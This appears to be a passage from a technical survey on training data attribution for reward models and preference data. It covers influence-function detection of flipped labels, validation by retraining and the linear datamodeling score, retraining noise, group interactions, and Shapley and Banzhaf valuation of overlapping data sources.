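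Min and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of influence in reward models. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and made two versions, each with some labels flipped to imitate careless annotators. In one, they marked the longer response as preferred in 20% of the pairs, which changed 6.56% of all labels. In the other, they flipped 4.17% of the labels to favour responses that two language models rated as sycophantic, meaning that they flatter or agree with the user. They trained a Llama 3 8B reward model on each version and computed the influence of every training pair.

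The target set for length bias held 2,629 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response, and the one for sycophancy held 171 pairs in which they preferred the less sycophantic response. These sets were chosen to expose each bias, so a flipped label should raise the target loss and have a positive influence. The table gives two measures of how well each score finds the flipped labels. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random flipped pair scores higher than a random unflipped one. Average precision is the share of flagged pairs that are flipped, averaged over thresholds.

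| Score | Length: AUC | Length: precision | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 0.237 | 0.711 | 0.121 |
| Low predicted probability of the label | 0.616 | 0.094 | 0.585 | 0.064 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.589 | 0.079 | 0.533 | 0.045 |
| Distance from the target pairs (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.082 | 0.560 | 0.052 |
| Distance from the nearest target pairs | 0.582 | 0.083 | 0.533 | 0.047 |
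| Random guessing | 0.500 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 0.042 |

The score in the second row ranks pairs in the same order as their margins, so it is equivalent to the simple score that worked well on randomly flipped labels. It does much worse here, probably because the reward model learned the bias from the flipped labels, so their margins didn't stand out. Influence also detected more flipped labels than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro at the same false alarm rate.

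Precision is still low. To catch 80% of the labels flipped to favor longer responses, a developer would also have to flag 34% of the unflipped pairs. About 790 of the 5,500 flagged pairs, or 14%, would have flipped labels. For sycophancy, precision is 6%.

Some of the success with length bias may also come from length alone. About a third of the pairs chosen for the treatment had to be flipped, so roughly two thirds already favoured the longer response. If that holds for the whole dataset, flagging every pair whose preferred response is longer would flag all the flipped pairs and about 72% of the others. This rule's AUC would be 0.64, higher than every other baseline in the table but well below that of influence. Min and colleagues did not test such a rule.

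Changing the target set reversed the result, even though the training data and reward model stayed the same. With target pairs in which people preferred the longer response, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, so the flipped pairs usually looked more helpful than the unflipped ones. As few as 50 target pairs were enough for good detection, but they had to resemble the training data. Target pairs from another dataset, HelpSteer2, in which the preferred response was shorter, gave an AUC of only 0.620.

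### Finding a wrong label is not measuring its contribution

A high AUC shows only that flipped pairs tend to rank above unflipped ones, not that the scores have the right size or that removing a high-scoring pair would improve the reward model. Kwon and colleagues found that DataInf sometimes detected wrong labels better than the influence values it approximates. They suggest that correctly labelled but ambiguous examples can also have a large influence, in which case a more accurate influence estimate can be worse at detecting wrong labels.

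Min and colleagues also flipped the labels of the pairs with the highest influence and retrained. In the length experiment, accuracy on the short-response target set rose from 49.9% to 59.4% when they flipped as many labels as they had originally corrupted, and to 64.1% when they flipped 1.5 times as many. The original, uncorrupted data gave only 58.5%, so flipping did more than repair the corruption and also fitted the model to the short responses preferred in the target set. Accuracy on pairs with longer preferred responses fell from 44.9% to 38.1%. Overall accuracy, weighted by the sizes of the two sets, stayed between 47% and 49%, even with the uncorrupted labels. This is no better than guessing and surprisingly low for a model of this size.

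The sycophancy experiment was more encouraging. Flipping the most labels raised accuracy from 55.6% to 71.9% on the less sycophantic target set and lowered it from 74.0% to 68.0% on the opposite set. The weighted average rose from 64% to 70%, but the two sets contain only 321 pairs in total. In both experiments, Min and colleagues measured the improvement on the same target pairs they had used to choose which labels to flip, which favours the method.

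They also looked for mistakes in the original labels. Four reviewers, including two of the study's authors, judged the 100 pairs with the highest influence and 100 random pairs without seeing the labels. With the length target set, the reviewers disagreed with the original label on 47 of the high-influence pairs, agreed on 38 and called 15 a tie. They disagreed on only 13 of the random pairs. With the sycophancy target set, they disagreed on 55 high-influence pairs and 33 random pairs. Influence can therefore help find doubtful labels in real data. But flipping all 100 high-influence labels in the length experiment would hardly help, because it would correct 47 labels and spoil 38. Some of the 47 may also be sincere differences of opinion.

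The same study simulates an expert, Alice, who has time to label only 432 pairs, and a non-expert, Bob, who labels 8,218. Both choose between responses using the human ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in HelpSteer2, but they weight the ratings differently. Alice slightly penalises verbosity, while Bob rewards it. The labels from five versions of Bob matched Alice's choices 73% of the time on average.

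Min and colleagues trained a reward model on Bob's labels, with Alice's as the target set. They then split Bob's pairs into higher-influence and lower-influence halves, fitted a linear classifier to separate the halves using the four ratings, and replaced Bob's weights with the classifier's. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%, while two methods based on distance from the target pairs reduced it. A real expert and non-expert would probably also disagree about the ratings themselves, and a person can't easily adopt a new set of weights. Even in this favourable setting, the reward model's accuracy rose by only 2.2%, much less than the accuracy of the labels did.

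## Do the estimates agree with what retraining shows?

Influence functions found flipped labels better than the simple scores did, but finding wrong labels is a different task from predicting the effect of removing pairs from the dataset. Researchers can check such predictions by retraining, but each check takes at least one training run, so they test either a few predictions about the pairs with the most extreme scores or many about random subsets.

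### Two ways to check a score

In a removal test, a developer sorts the pairs by their scores, removes a share from one end and retrains. The developer then compares the result with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen pairs. Removing the pairs scored as most harmful should raise accuracy, and removing those scored as most helpful should lower it more than random removal does. The test takes only a few training runs, but it covers only the extremes of the ranking. Errors are likely to be largest there, since a pair that matters little can reach the top if its estimate happens to be too high.

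The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced together with TRAK, tests the whole ranking. A developer draws $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influences $I_i$ of its pairs. The LDS is the correlation between these predictions and the results of training:

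$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[L(S_1), \dots, L(S_m)\big],\ \Big[\sum_{i \in S_1} I_i,\ \dots,\ \sum_{i \in S_m} I_i\Big]\Big)$$

Here $L(S_j)$ is the loss on one target pair after training on $S_j$, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the numbers. The score for a target set is the average over its pairs. Suppose the predictions rank five subsets 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and retraining ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four ranks are off by one, so the sum of squared differences is 4 and the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 4/(5 \times 24) = 0.8$.

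LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, so a method whose predictions are all 28% too small can still get a perfect score. The test also takes a lot of compute because it requires retraining many models. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500. *Bergson* (2026), which describes a software library, used 400 to check four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

### Removing pairs from a reward model's data

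Fein and Aranguiz-Dias ran the removal test on their summary reward model, which was trained on roughly 8,500 pairs from TL;DR, OpenAI's public dataset of summary comparisons. To save compute, they gave the model only the summaries, not the original posts. After each removal, they retrained with the same settings and measured accuracy on 1,000 other pairs.

The best result came from removing the most harmful 10%, which raised accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything. That is at most 15 of the 1,000 test pairs. An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If the accuracy is 60%, this gives

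$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{1000}} = 0.0155$$

so the 95% interval extends $1.96 \times 1.55 = 3.0$ points in each direction, twice the size of the gain. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias accordingly report that the gain is not statistically significant. With separate test sets for the two models, confirming a gain of 1.5 points would take about 8,200 pairs in each.

Both models answered the same test pairs, though, so comparing them pair by pair can be more sensitive. If the models disagree on 100 of the 1,000 pairs, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$ pairs by chance alone, so a lead of 15 is not statistically significant. If they disagree on only 50, the standard deviation is about 7, and a lead of 15 is just significant. Neither calculation includes random variation between training runs. The 10% cut was also the best of several the researchers tried,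 which makes a lucky result more likely.

A reward model trained on influence-filtered data also performed as well as one trained on the full dataset, with 15% fewer pairs. This is weak evidence for the influence scores, because the learning curves of other preference datasets suggest that removing a random 15% would also reduce performance only slightly.

The researchers compared influence with gradient similarity, the dot product of gradients without the inverse Hessian. Removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most harmful worked no better than random removal. Yet both methods ranked largely the same pairs as most harmful. If they removed mostly the same pairs, the difference between their results is more likely to be noise than a real advantage for influence.

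The result for helpful pairs is clearer. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity lowered accuracy to chance, while removing the 30% ranked most helpful by influence lowered it to about 56%. The six-point gap is 2.7 standard errors, even without the pair-by-pair comparison. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that helpful pairs lie where the loss is fairly flat, so the Hessian hardly matters and both methods work. If so, the two methods should pick similar pairs, but their lists of the most helpful pairs overlapped hardly more than they would by chance.

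A better explanation is that the two methods treat redundant pairs differently. The inverse Hessian in the influence estimate gives a low score to a pair that resembles many others, because the others would make up for its loss. Gradient similarity makes no such adjustment, so many pairs that teach the same common pattern can rank near the top together. Removing the top 30% of the dataset by gradient similarity could then remove most of that pattern at once. Influence scores may therefore be accurate for removing any one of these pairs but not for removing all of them together.

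### Should training use only the most helpful pairs?

Zhang and colleagues tested which range of gradient dot product scores is best to train on. They trained language models with DPO on pairs from UltraFeedback, without a separate reward model, so their results concern implicit rewards and the language models' responses. They split the 5,000 training pairs they had scored into thirds by score, and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third. They did this with two models, of 0.6 billion and one billion parameters, and measured the loss on 300 test pairs.

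Training on the most harmful third raised the test loss and pushed the average implicit margin below zero. With the most helpful third, the loss fell and then rose, which is the overfitting described earlier. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily. Overlapping groups of 60% showed a similar pattern.

They attribute this to noise in the target set. If some target labels are wrong, each pair's score is its true value plus an error, and the ranking becomes less reliable. Their derivation shows that noise weakens the correlation between scores and true values, but not that pairs in the middle of the ranking are better than those at the top. As long as the correlation is positive and the errors are symmetric, the pairs with the most helpful scores should still have the most helpful true values on average.

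A simpler explanation is that influence is a slope. Training on the most helpful third did lower the loss at first, as the slope predicts. But these pairs were chosen because they change the model in roughly the direction that lowers loss on the target set, so training on them alone repeats that change until it goes too far. The middle third probably contains more varied pairs. It also contains pairs that the model already predicts well, whose gradients are small regardless of direction.

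From this result Zhang and colleagues derive the truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between two cut-offs:

$$\delta_{\text{low}} < I_i < \delta_{\text{high}}$$

The rule discards the most helpful pairs along with the most harmful ones. Because gradients are slow to compute, the researchers replace influence with the two faster scores from the last section: the loss difference between the current model and a copy trained on the target set, and the implicit margin. They keep a pair only if both scores fall in their middle ranges.

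The correlations of 0.77 and 0.67 between the low-compute scores and influence are from early in training. By the fifth pass through the data, the correlation for the margin had fallen to 0.06 in the larger model, probably because a pair with a large margin has a small gradient, so its influence is near zero however well it agrees with the target set. Agreement fell less for the combined rule, whose selection overlapped with that of the truncated influence function by 77 to 78% after one pass and by 67% after five. For comparison, two unrelated selections that each keep 64% of the pairs would overlap by 64% on average.

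The main experiment used about 49,000 training pairs, 12,000 target pairs and five base models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters. An AI judge compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. The table gives the win percentage of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO, on two sets of prompts.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
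| All | 77.6 | 78.4 |
| Random 64% | 74.8 | 75.9 |
| 64% chosen by GPT-4's scores | 80.6 | 81.1 |
| 64% chosen by an outside reward model | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| 64% chosen by the two cheap scores | 84.0 | 87.1 |
| The 36% left over | 64.3 | 61.2 |

Across all five models, four sets of prompts and two training methods, training on the selected 50 to 64% of the data raised the win rate by an average of about nine percentage points over training on everything, a relative gain of 13.58%. The random subsets did slightly worse than the full data, so the smaller size doesn't explain the improvement. On the smallest model, where the researchers could also compute exact gradients, the scores that take less compute did about as well as the truncated influence function.

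Some of the advantage may come from the target set, which holds a fifth of all the labelled pairs. Selection uses those labels, but the model trained on "all" pairs isn't trained on them, so a fairer baseline would include the target pairs too. The discarded pairs were not mostly harmful, since Llama 3.1 8B still beat its starting point more than 60% of the time after training only on them.

### Do the scores add up over a group?

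The standard method predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that this ignores interactions between them. The error can be large, as the example of ten people comparing two responses shows. With eight votes for A and two for B, the reward gap was 1.386, and removing one vote was estimated to change the gap by −0.125 if the vote was for A and by +0.5 if it was for B.

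| Removed votes | Sum of the estimates | True change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| One for B | +0.50 | +0.69 |
| Both for B | +1.00 | Grows without limit |
| Four for A | −0.50 | −0.69 |
| Six for A | −0.75 | −1.39 |
| All eight for A | −1.00 | Falls without limit |

Without the two votes for B, the remaining eight are all for A, and the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues. The sum of the individual estimates instead predicts that the gap stops at 2.386, a probability of 0.92 for A. If all eight votes for A are removed, the predicted gap is +0.386, which wrongly implies that the model would still prefer A when both remaining votes are for B. All ten estimates add up to zero, so the method predicts that deleting the whole dataset would leave the gap unchanged.

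*Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) distinguishes two ways that scores for single examples can mislead about a group. Influence is joint when examples that matter little alone matter a great deal together. It is masked when an example seems unimportant until certain others are removed. In the simplest case, two duplicate pairs teach a reward model the same thing, so removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both loses what they taught.

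Even exact leave-one-out effects can fail to add up to the effect of removing subsets together. In the WildReward ablations described earlier, accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell by 22 points without the neutral replies and by 62 points without the corrected refusals. These sum to 84 points, but removing both lowered accuracy by only 51. Those effects came from retraining, so a gradient approximation can't explain the discrepancy, although each result rests on a single run.

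A high LDS does little to rule out such errors, because it is computed on random subsets. Suppose 100 near-identical pairs teach the model not to give out home addresses. A random half of the dataset will contain about 50 of them, and almost certainly at least one. The LDS therefore doesn't test the effect of removing all 100, which can happen when a source is removed.

For some groups, summed influence scores do predict the effect of removal well. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) removed groups of up to 200 nodes from the training data of a graph neural network, a model that classifies the points of a network. The correlation between the summed scores and the true change in loss dropped slightly when the groups grew beyond one node, but stayed above 0.75. Like the LDS, a correlation is unaffected by errors that shrink every prediction by the same factor.

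### Scores that allow for interactions

The methods above add up scores that come from gradients. To build a datamodel, researchers instead retrain on many subsets, record each result, and fit a formula that predicts the result from which parts of the data were present. A linear datamodel gives each part a fixed contribution and adds these up, so no other set of additive scores could fit those results better.

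Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, measured what the linear form misses. For part $j$ of the data, let $z_j$ be 1 if the part is present and 0 if it is absent. If either of two parts is enough to teach a fact, the result is

$$v = z_1 + z_2 - z_1 z_2$$

which is 1 if at least one part is present. Each part has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both lowers $v$ from 1 to 0. No linear formula can represent the product term. Including a separate term for every combination of 24 parts would take almost 17 million coefficients, so Heidari and colleagues use a sum of a few products instead:

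$$v = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j} \left(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j\right)$$

With 24 parts and four products, this formula has 192 parameters and can still describe interactions among all the parts. A related form that links the parts in a chain was also tested.

The first task was designed to have strong interactions between parts of the training data. Small language models had to combine three relations to answer a question, and several of the 24 parts taught the same relation, so some parts were interchangeable and others were useful only together. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel had a normalised error of 0.67 on new subsets, and the chain form had an error of 0.07. Always predicting the average result would give an error of about 1. The linear datamodel's error had already been 0.69 after 512 runs, so the problem was its additive form, not too few runs.

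The advantage was much smaller in ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation between subsets and a single model of the new kind explained 67%, with standard deviations of 5 and 8 points across repeated splits. On a news classification task, the chain form beat the simpler methods after 128 training runs but did worse than them over the full range of budgets. Additive scores may therefore be adequate when the parts of a dataset have mostly separate effects. Nobody can tell in advance whether this is true of a given preference mixture, and these experiments did not include reward models.

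Min, Chen and Li (2026), in *GRASP*, provide evidence from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of general text. Their method adds up a relevance score for each example and subtracts a penalty proportional to

$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i \in S} u_i \Big\rVert^2$$

where $u_i$ is a short summary of how example $i$ changes the model. Two examples with $u$ of length 1 add 4 to this quantity if they point in the same direction but only 2 if they are perpendicular. The method therefore expects less from a second example that repeats the first.

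The researchers retrained a 50-million-parameter language model on many subsets of a text collection. Averaged over five benchmarks, the LDS was 0.36 for GRASP, 0.17 for TracIn and 0.12 for TRAK. On 30 subsets with three random seeds each, GRASP scored 0.41 and its strongest competitor 0.24. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because GRASP also computes relevance differently from TracIn and TRAK. A rank correlation of 0.36 also leaves most of the order of the subsets unexplained.

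### How much of the disagreement is retraining noise?

Part of a low LDS may be the fault of the retrained models. If the researchers train once on each subset, every result includes the accidents of that run, which no attribution score could predict. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate the effect. Let $\lambda$ be the variance due to retraining noise divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. Averaging $R$ runs per subset divides the noise variance by $R$, so a method whose true correlation is $\rho$ gets a measured correlation of

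$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlation shrinks in much the same way. Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in three settings. The last two columns, computed from the formula, give the highest correlation a perfect method could reach.

| Model and task | $\lambda$ | One run per subset | Five runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
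| ResNet-9, classifying small images | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT, matching questions with sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2, predicting text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Adding more subsets doesn't remove this bias, but we can correct for it by measuring the noise. With two runs per subset, half the average squared difference between their results estimates the noise variance. We can then estimate the true correlation by subtracting the noise's share from the variance of the results. In these settings, two runs per subset reproduced the usual five-run score with a half to a fifth as many training runs overall.

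The LDS can work despite noise because two random halves of a dataset differ in thousands of examples, which together change the loss much more than a single pair does. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 pairs whose effects on a target loss add up and have a standard deviation of $\tau$. Across random halves, the loss then varies with a standard deviation of about $\tau\sqrt{5000}/2$, or $35\tau$. If $\lambda$ is 0.39, as for GPT-2, the retraining noise has a standard deviation of about $22\tau$. By the formula for repeated ablations, reducing the standard error of one pair's estimated effect to $\tau/2$ would take 3,900 training runs with the pair and 3,900 without it. For a pair with an effect of $10\tau$, reducing the standard error to half the effect would take 39 of each.

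Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured this noise for image classifiers. They used training sets of only 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs so that they could remove each image in turn and retrain ten times with different random choices. They then tested whether each removal changed the loss on each test image by more than chance would. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average p-value of 0.5.

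For the photographs, the average was 0.69 when every run started from different random parameters and 0.49 when only the order of the training data changed. For the digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025. Nguyen and colleagues found some pairs of training and test images with a reliable effect in every experiment, but such pairs were rare. They recommend using attribution scores only in those cases.

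Random starting parameters may affect reward models less, because most of the network starts from the same pretrained language model. But preference datasets are far larger than 500 examples, so each pair contributes less to the result.

The same noise complicates a later check on a much larger dataset. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, left out each of 5,000 handwritten digits in turn and retrained two models. Influence functions predicted the effects well for logistic regression, which has a single best solution, but no tested method did so for a small neural network. With one retrained network per digit, much of the measured effect was probably noise. Noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because most methods' LDS also fell on the neural network, and LDS measures larger effects. Most methods could still find flipped labels in the network's training data better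 than chance. Good detection of wrong labels is therefore poor evidence that a score predicts the effect of removing data.

Attribution scores are also noisy because they depend on the particular trained model that supplies the gradients. Averaging them over several models helps but requires more training. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained only a few models and made variants of them, either by switching off random parts of the network or by adding small adapters. This cut training time by up to 80% with a similar LDS.

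*MAGIC* (2025) avoids retraining noise by keeping the random choices of one training run fixed, so the retrained model differs only because of the missing data. It predicts the effect of removing a random 1% of the examples almost perfectly, but only for that run. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) instead treats the trained model as a random draw, so removing an example can change both the average result and how much results vary between runs. MAGIC's single-run estimates are useful to a developer who wants to know why a particular reward model makes a mistake. Someone deciding which pairs to keep for the next training run, with a new random seed, needs the average effect.

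## How is credit divided among sources that overlap?

Suppose a developer has three sources of preference pairs, A, B and C. B is an exact copy of A, and C covers different material. The developer trains a reward model on each combination of sources and measures each model's pairwise accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A, B or both | 60 |
| C | 56 |
| C with A, B or both | 66 |

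Together the three sources raise accuracy by 16 points. There are several reasonable ways to say how many of those points come from A.

| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain from the source alone | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

The leave-one-out effect suits decisions about deleting data. It correctly shows that the developer can delete either A or B without lowering performance. Deleting both would lower performance by ten points, so the developer has to recalculate the effects after every deletion.

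A or B is the best choice for a developer who can afford only one source, because they produce the largest gains on their own. After buying A, the developer would gain nothing from adding B but six points from adding C.

The Shapley value suits a developer who uses all three sources and wants to divide a payment among their owners. Payments based on leave-one-out effects would give the owners of A and B nothing, although their data supplies ten of the 16 points. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018), which proposes a design for an automated data market, gives this as a reason not to use them. Paying each owner for the gain from their source alone would mean paying for 26 points when the three sources together supply only 16. According to *Compensation Design* (2026), Parallel, a startup that builds a search engine for AI agents, estimates Shapley values to decide how much to pay publishers whose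 work the agents use.

### Overlap in real preference data

Exact copies are easier to remove than partial ones. Liu and colleagues compared all the sources behind Skywork-Reward-V2 and discarded any pair that matched another in conversation, preferred response and rejected response. UltraFeedback shows how partial copies can escape such a search. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. A popular version, UltraFeedback Binarized, pairs the highest-scored response with a random one of the other three (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, 2026). Another common version pairs it with the lowest-scored response. The two versions have the same prompts and preferred responses, but their rejected responses match only about a third of the time. A search for exact duplicates would therefore keep about two thirds of the second version,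 even though it adds little that is new.

One held-out part of the data for *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) includes two versions of the same dataset. Of its 24,806 pairs, 11,300 come from UltraFeedback and 10,842 from UltraFeedback Binarized, which together make up 89%. The study counts the two as one dataset family when it checks whether giving every family equal weight changes its results.

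### How the Shapley value works

To calculate the Shapley value, we add the sources one at a time, record how much each one raises the utility, and average its gains over all possible orders. Three sources can be added in six orders. In three of them, A comes before B and adds ten points. In the other three, it comes after B and adds nothing, so its average is five points. C adds six points in every order.

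With $n$ sources, the Shapley value of source $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where the sum covers every set $S$ of the other sources, including the empty set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sources in $S$ arrive before $i$. For three sources, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 when $S$ is a single source and 1/3 when $S$ contains both of the others. The value of A is therefore $10/3 + 0/6 + 10/6 + 0/3 = 5$.

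Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The values add up to the total gain (efficiency). Two sources that make the same difference to every set of other sources get the same value. A source that never makes any difference gets zero. When the utility is the sum of two measures, each source's value is the sum of its values under each measure. For example, if a benchmark averages chat and safety accuracy, a source's value on it is the average of its values on chat and on safety.

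Efficiency is the most disputed of the four. Wang and Jia (*Data Banzhaf*, 2022) point out that people who use values to find bad data need only the ranking, and doubling every value changes the total but not the ranking. Lin, Lu and colleagues (*An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, 2024) reply that the total does matter when the values determine payments. Even then, efficiency guarantees only that the shares add up to the measured gain, not that the utility used to measure it is the right one. Diehl and Wilson (*Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, 2025) show that equally defensible utilities can produce very different shares.

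The main obstacle is the number of training runs. An exact calculation for $n$ sources needs a model for every non-empty set of sources, or $2^n - 1$ models. Three sources require seven models, nine require 511 and twenty require more than a million. The 40 or more public sources behind Skywork-Reward-V2 would require over a trillion. Averaging over five random seeds multiplies each number by five.

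### Why the highest values can be a poor choice

When sources overlap, choosing the ones with the highest Shapley values may not produce the most accurate reward model. Suppose C adds only four points instead of six. The values are then 5 for A, 5 for B and 4 for C. A developer who has room for two sources and picks the highest values would train on A and B and get 60% accuracy, while A and C would give 64%.

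Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, show that this problem is general. Their example has three data suppliers and a test set with three equal parts. In one case, each supplier's data covers a different part. In the other, the first two suppliers have the same data, which covers two parts, and the third supplier's data covers the last part. Each supplier has a Shapley value of one third in both cases. But the first and third suppliers' data together cover two thirds of the test set in the first case and all of it in the second. Someone who saw only the Shapley values couldn't tell which case they came from, because three numbers can't preserve the results for all seven combinations of suppliers.

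Without further assumptions about the utility, no rule that uses only Shapley values, or only leave-one-out effects, can reliably beat guessing at which of two subsets is better. This is a proven worst-case result, and real utilities are not arbitrary. When a dataset mixes good and bad examples, and replacing a bad one with a good one never lowers performance, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values finds the best subset of that size. Datasets with mislabelled pairs roughly fit this description, but redundant sources don't, because the usefulness of one depends on whether the developer already has the other.

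### Copying a source to earn more

The Shapley value also rewards suppliers for copying their own data. Suppose the owner of A registers a second copy under another name. Accuracy doesn't change, but three identical sources now share the ten points, so the owner of A gets two thirds of them and the owner of B gets one third.

One proposed remedy is the Banzhaf value, which began as a measure of voting power. It is a source's average contribution to all sets of the other sources, with the same weight for each set:

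$$\phi_i^{\text{Banzhaf}} = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Banzhaf and Shapley values are the same in the original example, but they differ once the owner of A makes more copies. The table shows each owner's total, and C stays at 6 throughout.

| Copies held by the owner of A | Shapley: owner of A | Shapley: owner of B | Banzhaf: owner of A | Banzhaf: owner of B |
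|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |

Under the Banzhaf value, the owner of A gains nothing from adding a second copy and loses from adding a third. But each added copy also halves B's value, even though B's owner has done nothing. The values also no longer add up to the total gain. With two copies of A, they add up to 13.5 instead of 16, so someone has to decide what happens to the rest of the payment.

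Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) prove in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that both patterns hold whenever sources have diminishing returns, meaning that a source never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set within it. When sources arrive in a random order, only the first copy of a source adds anything. The first of two copies tends to arrive earlier than a single copy would, when there is less other data and the gain is larger. In one of their examples, a source adds 3 points if it arrives first, 2 on average if it arrives second and 1 if it arrives last. Its Shapley value is 2, but copying it once raises the owner's total Shapley value to 2.33, while the total Banzhaf value stays at 2.

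An experiment in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) shows the same effect with trained models. One party had images of the digits 0 and 8, and another had images of 2 and 8. As the second party added up to four copies of its data, its combined Shapley value rose and the first party's fell.

But preference data doesn't always have diminishing returns. In the WildReward ablations, adding the neutral replies lowered accuracy on refusals when the training data lacked the corrected labels, but raised it when the data included them. The neutral replies were worth more when the model had more data, so the theorems don't cover this case.

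### Retraining noise

The Banzhaf value is also less sensitive to retraining noise. Suppose a developer trains one model on each of the 511 sets of nine sources, and each model's accuracy has independent noise with a standard deviation of half a point. By the formulas above, the resulting standard deviation is 0.11 points for a source's Shapley value and 0.04 points for its Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value spreads its weight evenly over all the models, whereas the Shapley value places a ninth of its weight on the single comparison between the full dataset and the dataset without that source.

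A leave-one-out effect from two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.71 points. But calculating all nine leave-one-out effects requires only ten models. With 511 runs, the developer could train each model 51 times, reducing the standard deviation to 0.10. The Shapley value for sources is therefore more stable than the leave-one-out effect mainly because it uses more training runs.

Noise is a much bigger problem for single examples. Wang and Jia repeatedly estimated the values of individual training images, changing only the random seeds. The rankings from different runs were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.001 for leave-one-out effects and 0.038 for Shapley values.

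### Estimating the values with fewer runs

The usual shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all orders. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses 64 orders and stores the result for each set, so no set is used to train a model twice. For twenty sources, this requires training at most about 1,200 models instead of a million. It saves little for nine sources, since 64 orders could include most of the 511 sets.

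In the three-source example, A adds either ten points or none, with a standard deviation of 5. The average over 64 random orders therefore has a standard error of $5/\sqrt{64} = 0.6$ points, not counting noise from retraining. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) also describes stratified sampling, which estimates a source's average contribution separately for each set size and then combines the averages.

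The Banzhaf value can be estimated more efficiently. Wang and Jia draw random sets in which each source has an even chance of being included. They estimate a source's value as the average utility of the sets with the source minus that of the sets without it, so every trained model contributes to the estimate for every source. They prove that, among the Shapley value and its relatives, only the Banzhaf value can be estimated efficiently in this way.

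Another approach reduces the compute needed for each training run. Lin and colleagues, working on image generators, removed some parameters from a fully trained model and briefly trained the smaller model further on each sampled set. They estimated the value of each contributor's images as a group because, as with influence scores, the values of individual images may not add up to the group's effect.

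### Nine models instead of 511

*Data Valuation for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Tamine, Sakhi and Heymann, 2025) shows how to estimate the utility of every set of sources from one model per source. The method applies to language models trained directly on preferences, with DPO or similar algorithms, and not to separate reward models. The first version, from December 2025, used four sources and one small language model. A later version uses nine sources and gives a full proof.

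Developers normally pool the preference pairs from all sources and train on them together, keeping the original model as the reference. Tamine and colleagues instead train on one source at a time. After each source, the updated model becomes both the starting point and the reference for the next.

The DPO loss depends only on how much training changes the log-probability gap between two responses, relative to the reference model, so the best change for a given source is the same for any reference model. If $f_i(x,y)$ is the change that source $i$ makes to the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$, training on that source multiplies the response's probability by $e^{f_i(x,y)}$ and rescales. Training on a second source then multiplies it by that source's own factor and rescales again. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so the final model depends only on which sources it was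 trained on.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. For a set of sources $S$,

$$\log \pi_S(y|x) = \log \pi_0(y|x) + \sum_{i \in S}\big[\log \pi_i(y|x) - \log \pi_0(y|x)\big] + c_S(x)$$

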